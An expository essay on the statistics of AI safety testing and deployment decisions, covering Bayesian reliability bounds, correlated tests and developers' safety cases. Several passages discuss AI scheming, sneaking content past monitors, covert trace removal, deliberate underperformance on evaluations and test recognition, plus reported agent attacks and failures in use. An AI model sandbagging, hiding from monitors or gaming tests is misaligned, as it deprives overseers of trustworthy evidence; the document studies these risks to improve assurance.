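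The rarer the harm, the stronger one observed failure is as evidence compared with a clean result. In a test of 520 prompts, a failure is stronger evidence than a clean result if the unsafe harm rate is below about 0.13%. With 100,000 prompts, that threshold falls to about one in 144,000. For an unsafe rate of one in 100,000 and a test of 520 prompts, Kaur calculates that one failure provides 266 times as many bits of evidence as a clean result. But a model with that harm rate has only a 0.5% chance of showing any failure in 520 prompts, so testers will almost certainly get a clean result and learn almost nothing from it.

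### Adding what the assessor already knows

For harms this rare, most of the confidence has to come from outside the test. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that a model is good, meaning it fails once in a million uses, and a 10% chance that it is bad. She then sees 5,000 trials without a failure.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is bad, and the model then passes her test. If a bad model fails once in 1,000 uses, it would have only a 0.7% chance of passing, so her estimate falls to under 0.1%. If a bad model fails once in 100,000 uses, it would have a 95% chance of passing, so her estimate falls only to 9.6%. In the second case, she already had nearly all of her confidence in the model before the test.

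Real assessors can seldom say that a system has one of two exact failure rates. They could spread their belief over all possible rates, but few people can defend such a detailed prior distribution, and small changes to it can matter a great deal. Conservative Bayesian inference, which dates from 2011, requires less of them. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of an assessor who wants to claim that a system fails on fewer than one in 10,000 demands. The method has four steps:

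1. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend. Here she is 75% confident, from her knowledge of the design, that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000.
2. She considers every prior distribution that agrees with this statement.
3. She finds the one that gives the least support to her claim. It puts 75% of the probability on a rate of exactly one in 100,000 and 25% on a rate just above one in 10,000.
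4. She updates that prior on the clean result and reports the confidence it gives her.

The prior in step 3 is the worst because it makes a clean result support her claim as little as possible. Under this prior, a good system has the highest failure rate her stated belief allows, which makes it as unlikely as possible to have passed, while a system that violates her claim does so by the smallest possible margin, which makes it as likely as possible to have passed.

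After *n* clean trials, her confidence is:

0.75 × (1 − 0.00001)^*n* / [0.75 × (1 − 0.00001)^*n* + 0.25 × (1 − 0.0001)^*n*]

This comes to 88% after 10,000 clean trials and 99% after about 39,000. Anyone who accepts her 75% and agrees that the trials were independent should be at least that confident.

The worst prior depends on the claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, find the worst prior for predicting that a system will get through its next *m* uses without failure. Suppose the same assessor has seen 100,000 clean trials. She can be more than 99.9% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. But by Salako and Muhammad's formula, she can be only 34% confident that the next 100,000 uses will be free of failures. For that prediction, the worst case is a system that fails about once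 in 56,000 uses, because it has a fair chance of passing the test but would probably fail during the next 100,000 uses.

For ordinary harms, a regulator may need to know only that the failure rate is low. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, the regulator needs to predict that none of the next 100,000 uses will fail, and a test with no failures supports that prediction much less well than it supports a low failure rate.

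### When more clean results reduce confidence

The calculation so far has assumed that the trials are independent. Salako and Zhao let the assessor doubt this too. In the extreme case of positive correlation, the tests all succeed or fail together. That might happen if every test input is easy, or if the judge can't recognize a failure. A bad system would then have almost the same chance of passing a million tests as of passing one.

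Suppose the assessor gives this possibility a 5% chance. In the worst case, that 5% belongs to the system that violates her claim. Her confidence now rises and then falls:

| Clean trials | Confidence if she is sure the trials are independent | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 35,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 9% |

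The fall occurs because a good system that fails on average once in 100,000 trials has less than a 1% chance of getting through 500,000 without failing. A clean result on that many trials is so unlikely for such a system that it begins to suggest something is wrong with the test.

Salako and Zhao also prove that if an assessor spreads her belief smoothly over all failure rates and gives positive correlation any chance at all, the lowest confidence she can justify eventually tends to zero. Doubt about negative correlation, where failures and successes tend to alternate, makes almost no difference when testing has produced no failures.

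Even a tiny doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the conclusion they support. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, an assessor who is sure that the tests are independent can be 99% confident, after 100,000 tests without a failure, that the failure rate is below 0.0047%. If she instead thinks there is a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated, her 99% confidence bound rises to 10%, about 2,000 times as high.

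Confidence that a system meets its target doesn't collapse if the system might have no faults. Salako and Zhao consider a nuclear protection system simple enough for this to be possible. If the assessor is 70% confident that it has no faults and has a 5% doubt about correlation, her confidence that it meets its target never falls, though it can't rise above about 93%. They don't think assessors can make this argument for self-driving cars, whose software relies on imperfect machine learning. It is even harder to believe that a general-purpose language model has no faults.

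A few failures among many successes can strengthen the evidence from testing, because they show that the tests don't all have to turn out the same way and that the judge can recognize a failure. Confidence can then approach certainty, although that takes many more trials. AI testers could get part of this benefit by planting known harmful answers among those they send to the judge, but they would still have to deal with models that recognize tests.

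These results are worst cases. An assessor who has good reasons to think the worst case is unlikely can add them to her stated beliefs and recalculate. She can also use the method to decide what to work on, which here is her doubt about the test rather than the number of trials.

### Whether anyone has a prior for a frontier model

Defenders of this approach say that knowledge of a system's design, combined with testing, can give real but modest confidence. Salako and Muhammad list some of the evidence behind a prior, including successful operation elsewhere, detailed analysis of parts of the code and the quality of the development process. Aviation is the defenders' best example. Levy and Perl describe DO-178, the standard for airborne software, which requires developers to document and trace every stage of their work. They report that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure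 of software certified this way, though this excludes crashes to which software contributed while working as specified.

Critics reply that for very rare failures, the prior does nearly all the work. One can see how much by comparing two assessors who want to claim a failure rate below one in 10,000. One begins with 75% confidence that the rate is at most one in 100,000, and the other with 20%. Both use the worst-case prior and assume independent trials:

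| Confidence before testing | After 520 clean trials | After 5,000 | After 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75.9% | 82.5% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 20.8% | 28.2% | 95.7% |

The two sides disagree almost as much after 520 clean trials as they did before, but they nearly agree after 50,000. Both can accept this table. Testing can settle their disagreement when the number of trials is several times larger than one divided by the failure rate in question, and contributes very little when the number is much smaller. For a catastrophe that might occur once in a billion uses, any affordable test would have far too few trials.

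The dispute is therefore about what could justify confidence of 75%, or any other figure, before the test. Engineers can read the code of a reactor protection system and analyse what it will do. Levy and Perl point out that this doesn't work for neural networks, because their safety-relevant behaviour is spread across learned weights that are hard to analyse this way.

A developer could use evidence from earlier models instead. Salako and Zhao mention versions of conservative Bayesian inference for cases where a new system replaces an old one and the evidence suggests that it is no worse. If the old model handled 100 million conversations without a catastrophe, that would be much better evidence than any test before release. But the premise that the new model is no worse is doubtful for AI. In OpenAI's data, for example, extremist content was rare with both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but twenty times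 as common with GPT-5.1. A new model may also have dangerous abilities that the old one lacked, and the old model's record contains no information about how the new model will use them.

Refusing to commit to a prior doesn't solve the problem. If an assessor treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the test, then after 100,000 uses without a failure, the chance that the next 100,000 will also be free of failures is only about 50%.

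The critics seem to be right about catastrophic failures of frontier models. Developers don't yet know enough about a model's design to justify a prior strong enough for such claims. But the defenders are right that tests can support more modest claims, since a few thousand independent trials can show that a harm rate is below one in 1,000, even to someone who began with serious doubts. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about conventional software in 1993. They accepted that combining several kinds of evidence could raise the reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not to the levels that the most critical systems require.

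### Estimating rare failures from smaller samples

Some researchers try to estimate the rate of a rare failure from more common events. The simplest way is to use a stricter scoring rule. Kaur notes that a judge who also flags borderline answers finds a higher harm rate, which can make a category of harm measurable again with a test of practical size. For example, testers who count partial instructions for a weapon as well as complete ones will have more failures to study. But they will also need a premise about how often a partial answer becomes a complete one, and they can't get it from the test if no complete answer appears.

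Levy and Perl's certification proposal uses a method called RoMA, which they illustrate with a car's automatic braking system that has to recognize pedestrians. Testers make many slightly altered copies of one image, for example with glare or scratches on the lens. For each copy, they record the network's confidence in its most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or do so after a mathematical transformation, the testers can use the normal curve to calculate how often a score will be high enough to cause a mistake, even if they never observe one.

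Fitting a normal curve to test scores can produce very small failure probabilities from very little data. If a mistake requires a score six standard deviations above the average, the normal curve gives a probability of about one in a billion. But this estimate depends almost entirely on the far end of the curve, where there are no observations. If the scores instead follow a slightly different bell curve, Student's *t* distribution with ten degrees of freedom, with the same average and standard deviation, the probability is about one in 38,000. With a hundred scores, a standard test of normality would usually miss the difference.

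Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores often fail the normality test when researchers apply the method to language models with random typing errors. The formal guarantee then no longer holds. They cite an experiment in which the estimates were still accurate, at 94.44% and 93.94% against true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. This is encouraging for failures that happen about 6% of the time, but it is hardly evidence about failures that happen one time in a billion, since an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times that rate.

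To certify the whole braking system, testers would average the results over many images and use Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far a sample average can be from the true one. Levy and Perl say developers can use it to calculate in advance how many samples they need. For a limit of one in a billion and 99% confidence, they would need more than two billion billion images. The braking example is a proposal and has no measured failure rate. The method also treats failures as random accidents and leaves out deliberate attacks, which are a large part of the concern about catastrophic misuse of AI.

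Extrapolating from a series of repairs has similar problems. Butler and Finelli took a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six repairs, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the rates. To reach the reliability that a flight computer needs, the trend had to continue for another 17 repairs, down to a rate about a hundred billion times lower than any in the data. Even if the trend continued, finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across six programs, the time needed to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

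A developer might also treat a rare failure as a combination of more common ones. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 1,000, and a separate monitor misses one dangerous answer in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous answer reaches a user once in a million requests, and the developer can estimate each rate from a few thousand trials. But the same requests may cause both to fail, perhaps because the user has written them in code. If all the model's dangerous answers are to such requests, and the monitor misses half of those answers, one reaches a user every 2,000 requests.

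Butler and Finelli made the same objection to systems in which several separately written programs vote on what to do. They argued that experiments can't establish that the programs fail independently at such low rates. The AI developer could check the combined rate of one in a million directly, but that would take about three million trials without a failure.

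## How developers and reviewers have used test results in deployment decisions

Developers release models after seeing far fewer than 30 million failure-free answers. They combine test results with written arguments, comparisons with earlier models and limited trials, and the weight they give to a pass rate varies widely.

### Pass rates and thresholds

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 rely mainly or only on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish more serious harms from less serious ones.

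Yu and colleagues object when researchers call these shares probabilities of unsafe behaviour. One reason is that a share of test prompts leaves out how often people send such requests. They suggest a correction:

rate in use = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of this kind

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, self-harm accounted for 0.05% of queries and sexual content for 5.93%. The formula therefore gives about 1 unrefused request per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 900 for sexual content. (Yu and colleagues print 120 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from their formula.)

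The correction still assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test prompts. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.1 allow a rough check, although OpenAI's categories and users differ from those behind the prevalence estimates. The formula predicts 22 hateful replies per 100,000, compared with 38 in real use. For sexual replies, it predicts 391 per 100,000, compared with 53 in real use.

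Developers seldom base a release decision on one such rate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading companies rely on capability thresholds, which describe dangerous abilities that call for a response. Some companies, such as Meta in its 2025 framework, treat crossing a threshold as a reason to stop a release. Anthropic and OpenAI use theirs to decide which safeguards a model needs. In both cases, test results are evidence about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

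### DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities needed for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining the argument. Their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning more explicitly than most developers do.

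DeepMind's main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The argument has three steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. It also needs basic situational awareness, which means knowing what it is and where it is running, and being able to use that knowledge.
2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities.
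3. Therefore, the model can't cause severe harm.

This argument only requires DeepMind to show that the model lacks one necessary ability, which is easier to test than whether the model has good intentions.

DeepMind used five tests of stealth. In one, the model had to notice a chance to do something subversive, do it and remove the traces. In another, it had to get prohibited content past a monitor. The remaining three concerned long-term rule-breaking, patterns of oversight and the sabotage of people's decisions. DeepMind also used eleven tests of situational awareness. In nine of them, the model had to work out that finishing its task required changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs.

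Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly enough on these tests for DeepMind to conclude that it lacked the abilities. The reviewers examined that conclusion by asking how much more probable the results would be if each claim were true than if it were false:

| Claim | Support for the stealth claim | Support for the situational awareness claim |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reflect the ability that matters in real use | Moderate | Weak |
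| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability | Weak | Weak |

A likelihood ratio makes the same comparison, but the reviewers did not publish numbers. They considered the necessary probabilities too subjective and thought the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing. The two people who did the weighing found it useful for examining the evidence from different angles, but made little direct use of the results. This is a practical difficulty for anyone who hopes to summarize a whole safety case with a likelihood ratio.

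The reviewers complain that the eleven tests amount to only about three distinct ones, because nine are so similar. This similarity weakens the evidence. Suppose a model without situational awareness always fails each test, while a model with it fails each one half the time. If all eleven tests were independent, eleven failures would be 2,048 times as probable for the model without situational awareness. With only three independent tests, three failures would be eight times as probable.

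The evidence would be weaker still if a model with the ability might fail on purpose. A model that always did so would produce the same results as a model that couldn't pass, so the likelihood ratio would be 1. DeepMind listed this possibility among the doubts about its own case. The reviewers criticize DeepMind for giving no reason to rule it out. They also point out that the argument is partly circular, because a model that lacks situational awareness is less likely to fail deliberately, but DeepMind was trying to show that its model lacks situational awareness.

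The reviewers also complain that DeepMind gave neither proof nor a supporting argument that the model wasn't underperforming. Requiring proof is too strict, since a developer can have good evidence without it. The complaint about the missing argument is more reasonable.

### Harm without stealth

The first step of DeepMind's argument rests largely on an analogy with employees, so better tests would not have fixed it. Ordinary oversight stops nearly all employees from doing severe harm, and DeepMind inferred from this that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do such harm.

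The reviewers respond with two accidents in which a single bad change got past ordinary controls without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

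The CrowdStrike example is better than the Knight Capital one, because the reviewers define severe economic harm as losses above $1 billion and Knight Capital lost less than half of that. A harmful change that a model made deliberately could pass through the same controls if it looked like an ordinary mistake, so both examples are relevant to DeepMind's concern about scheming even though they were accidents.

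The reviewers also describe how a model could cause harm without scheming. In their example, an engineer gives a coding agent broad access to the settings of a cloud service. The agent makes a change that passes the automatic checks, and a colleague approves it without noticing that it makes an outage more likely. Under heavy use, the service fails for hospitals and airlines. The agent needs skill at changing code to cause this harm, but not stealth or situational awareness.

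This scenario is a problem for DeepMind's main claim, which covers all severe harm, but not for the narrower claim in the paper's text, which covers scheming. DeepMind also words the main claim more strongly, stating that the model "could not" cause the harm, whereas its summary describes the model as "almost certainly incapable", which leaves room for error. A follower of Neyman could accept the summary as a reason to act but would object to the main claim as an assertion about the model.

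DeepMind believed that its case would hold for the near future despite the doubts it had listed. It did not estimate how much risk those doubts left or explain why that risk was acceptable. Nobody could yet accept the remaining risk by the standards of Assurance 2.0, which the reviewers used. If DeepMind relied on the case for a release, it took that risk without publishing an assessment of it.

It is unclear whether DeepMind relied on the case when it decided to release Gemini 2.5. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case and reports that an experimental version of the model did not reach the alert threshold for any dangerous ability. But DeepMind's later safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers could not tell whether the case had informed the release, but they judged it by the standards for a release decision. Some of their criticisms would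 matter much less if the case was only research.

Even the kind of use the case covers is uncertain. DeepMind wrote about "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. A linking assumption that is reasonable for a small research team might be false for the engineers who maintain Android and Gmail.

### Ratings by comparison with earlier models

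In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic often rates a new model's risk by comparing the model with an earlier one. For example, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic argues that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already rated as posing very low alignment risk, and reports that Opus 5 has no new concerning alignment properties. If a model is no more capable than an earlier one and no worse aligned, it should be about as safe in similar use.

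This argument depends less on the pass rate than a direct claim about the harm rate does. A biased test can still compare two models fairly if the bias affects both equally. But the rating then depends on how well Anthropic assessed the earlier model.

Small errors can also add up over a series of comparisons. Suppose each new model is 20% riskier than the last, and the tests are too imprecise to detect the increase. After five releases, the risk will be about 2.5 times as high, even though every comparison found no difference. Anthropic does sometimes report an increase. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, it rated the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models.

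Such comparisons require a separate argument for their starting point. In a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through its own actions was "very low but not negligible". The company had promised to write such reports for its most capable models to avoid relying on difficult and subjective assessments of their capabilities. Its first report under the current version of its safety policy considers safeguards as well as capabilities.

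That change matters more as models get better at dangerous tasks. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the model did so well on many tests that they no longer showed a useful upper limit on its abilities. Anthropic still concluded that catastrophic risk was low, but this conclusion required judgement. A developer in this position can no longer argue that the model is incapable of harm, so it has to argue that the model will behave well or that safeguards will stop it, and tests of its abilities provide little evidence for either.

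"Very low" is also hard to use in a decision. Probabilities of one in 1,000 and one in a million might both be called very low, but a regulator who considers a catastrophe 10,000 times worse than a delay should accept only the second. Without a number or range, she can't tell whether Anthropic's rating meets her standard.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic's reassurance sometimes goes further than the card's evidence supports, but does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. The paper's concerns include the validity of the behavioural measures, the model's ability to recognize tests, and Anthropic's use of very similar models as judges. If a judge has the same blind spots as the model it assesses, collecting more of its answers won't reveal them.

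In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz is more worried about the trend. Anthropic rated the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz argues that abilities are improving faster than alignment, and that the absence of a disaster so far is only modest evidence against rising risk. The arithmetic supports the second point. If each release had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, ten releases would pass without one 90% of the time, compared with 99% of the time if the chance were 0.1%. Ten releases without a disaster therefore give a likelihood ratio of 0.91 for the higher figure against the lower, which is almost no evidence for the lower one.

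### Failures that appeared only in use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole runs. It then restored limited access.

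A model that works for hours has many more chances to do something unwanted than one that answers a single question. OpenAI therefore concluded that tests are most useful when they reflect the kinds and lengths of run in deployment. It also reports that doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. This supports a linking assumption, although mainly for failures similar to those OpenAI had already seen.

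Test results can also affect training before a developer has anything to release. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for desired results) for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company also held back its largest planned run while it gathered "more evidence of alignment". These steps followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI later said it restarted the large run on 28 August.

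OpenAI could justify this pause without claiming that Astra was dangerous. In Neyman's terms, the company adjusted its behaviour to what it had observed. OpenAI's study of replayed conversations fits the middle view better, because it tested the assumption that connects its predictions with real use.

### Whether bad results count for more than good ones

OpenAI paused after seeing preliminary evidence of danger but wanted more evidence of alignment before it continued. Much of this apparent double standard follows from the different consequences of pausing unnecessarily and continuing despite a real danger.

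The regulator who considers an unsafe release ten times worse than a delay accepts at most a 9% chance that a model is dangerous. Suppose she begins by putting that chance at 10%. A test produces a warning sign in 60% of dangerous models and 20% of acceptable ones:

| Test result | Chance that the model is dangerous | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 10% | Delay |
| Warning sign | 25% | Delay |
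| No warning sign | 5% | Release |

The warning sign multiplies the odds of danger by three, and its absence halves them, so neither result is much stronger evidence than the other. After a warning sign, the regulator should delay the model even if she thinks it is probably acceptable. A bad result can justify a pause even when it is too weak to justify the claim that the model is dangerous.

Bad results are also stronger evidence than reassuring ones when the claim is about what a model can do, because a failed attempt may only mean that the tester gave the model poor tools. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects on similar grounds to treating the model's failures in some experiments as a lack of ability. The model had idled for eight hours of a 24-hour study that cost $10,000. Mowshowitz argues that a skilled user would have stepped in, changed the instructions or tried again, so the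 model should be judged on how well it does with that help.

Developers sometimes trust good results more readily than bad ones. According to the reviewers, DeepMind assumes in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models the company develops before the next regular round of tests will stay below the dangerous level too. Applying a good result to these untested models requires a premise about how fast abilities grow, and DeepMind is trying to improve some abilities, such as planning, that would also make a model better at scheming.

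A bad test result leads to further review. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a Google DeepMind policy under which the company's governance bodies review and approve its response when a model reaches an alert threshold. That review is sensible, but a good result deserves just as much scrutiny when people will rely on it for a release.

Giving bad results more weight than good ones isn't always justified. If a judge wrongly labels one harmless answer in 100 as harmful, a model that never does harm will still appear to fail about five of 520 test prompts because of the judge's errors. A developer should therefore check failures before treating them as evidence of danger, though it can reasonably delay the release while it does so.

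### What official rules ask for

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to making the middle view official. According to Ziosi and colleagues, under the code, developers should set criteria for acceptable risk and leave a safety margin. The margin should allow for the model improving after the assessment, testers failing to bring out its full abilities, and people getting around the safeguards, each of which can make a linking assumption fail.

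Developers may need to add a large safety margin to test scores. Better tools made GPT-4 Turbo about 14 times as successful at exploiting buffer overflows, so doubling the original score as a precaution would still have left the estimate about seven times too low.

Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks often omit such margins. They also point out that AI developers, unlike aircraft makers, set their own thresholds. Two companies could reach opposite decisions on the same evidence, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the companies disagreed about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

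Under the code, developers should also explain in a report why they are going ahead with a deployment. They can express risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", or in numbers. Words are practical when nobody has the data for a number, but the code allows ratings as vague as "very low".

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them using standardized protocols that reflect the state of the art. A standard protocol makes results easier to compare, but it doesn't ensure that the test prompts are a random sample of real use. Similarly, a developer who follows the NIST guide to benchmark statistics still has to relate the wider population of questions to real use.

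Companies have begun to adapt their documents to these rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes how the company assesses severe risks under the EU rules and a Californian law on frontier AI. It covers publicly released models and, for risks from models evading oversight, some that OpenAI uses only internally. Internal use matters because developers often use their most advanced models internally before releasing them. Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know much less about how companies make decisions about internal use than about public releases.

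### Objections from safety engineers and other critics

Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers start building their safety cases too late. A developer that removed dangerous material from the training data and recorded why it made each design choice would have reasons, independent of its final tests, to expect its system to be safe. The reviewers of DeepMind's case also want evidence about how a company trains, monitors and changes its systems, because a good test result can't show that staff will respond properly when something goes wrong.

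According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that writing safety cases distracts developers from gathering evidence. They answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. Ziosi and colleagues are less confident, because engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies with well-understood hazards, and a polished case for a new kind of system could give people a false sense of safety.

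Outsiders also have trouble checking the evidence that developers do publish. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the most consequential claims are often the hardest to reproduce. A researcher can usually rerun a standard image test, but a company may report only a summary of its search for weapons-related abilities in a model. Without knowing the method, an outsider can't estimate how often that search would find an ability that the model has.

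Publishing dangerous prompts could help people misuse a model, so Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that trusted reviewers see sensitive material in confidence. If that is impossible, a paper could still mention the result but not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold. This seems right for a scientific paper, but a regulator has to decide anyway and may reasonably give some weight to a result she can't fully check.

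Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that a safety case no longer proves that anyone understands the system, partly because AI can write convincing documents. They want decision-makers to show that they can explain, reason with, challenge and revise the argument for safety, and predict what would follow from a change. Decision-makers would also have to state what they don't understand and whether it matters.

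The proposal's creators have applied it only to a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for its machines. They designed questions for the person in charge but did not try them on real decision-makers. Understanding a test can't make it more representative, but it might lead an executive to ask whether any of the 520 prompts were in Hindi before she approved a release in India.

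Meeting all these demands takes time, and meanwhile patients may go without a useful medical tool and programmers without a better way to find security flaws. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's new controls add 20% to computing costs during development and that customers will probably wait longer for new models. Established safety engineering already takes such drawbacks into account. Under a common British principle, a company must reduce a tolerable risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so it need not take every conceivable precaution.

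A stronger argument for going ahead with deployment is that some evidence comes only from use. OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways that its existing tests had missed, so running more of those tests might not have helped. OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, releasing systems in stages and learning from each one. Anthropic limits exposure in another way. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two forms of one model, with extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity on the version for general use.

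The case for a staged release depends on how rare and how serious the harm is. Suppose a model would be used a million times a day and does harm once in 10,000 uses. A full release would cause about 100 harms on the first day. If the developer instead gave the model to a random 1% of users, it would expect one harm a day and, with good monitoring, would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one within three days. For problems such as rude answers or faulty code, the developer could learn about them this way with little harm done. If the harm is a catastrophe that happens once in a billion uses, the same trial would almost certainly find nothing, and the developer might not learn of the problem until the catastrophe happened.
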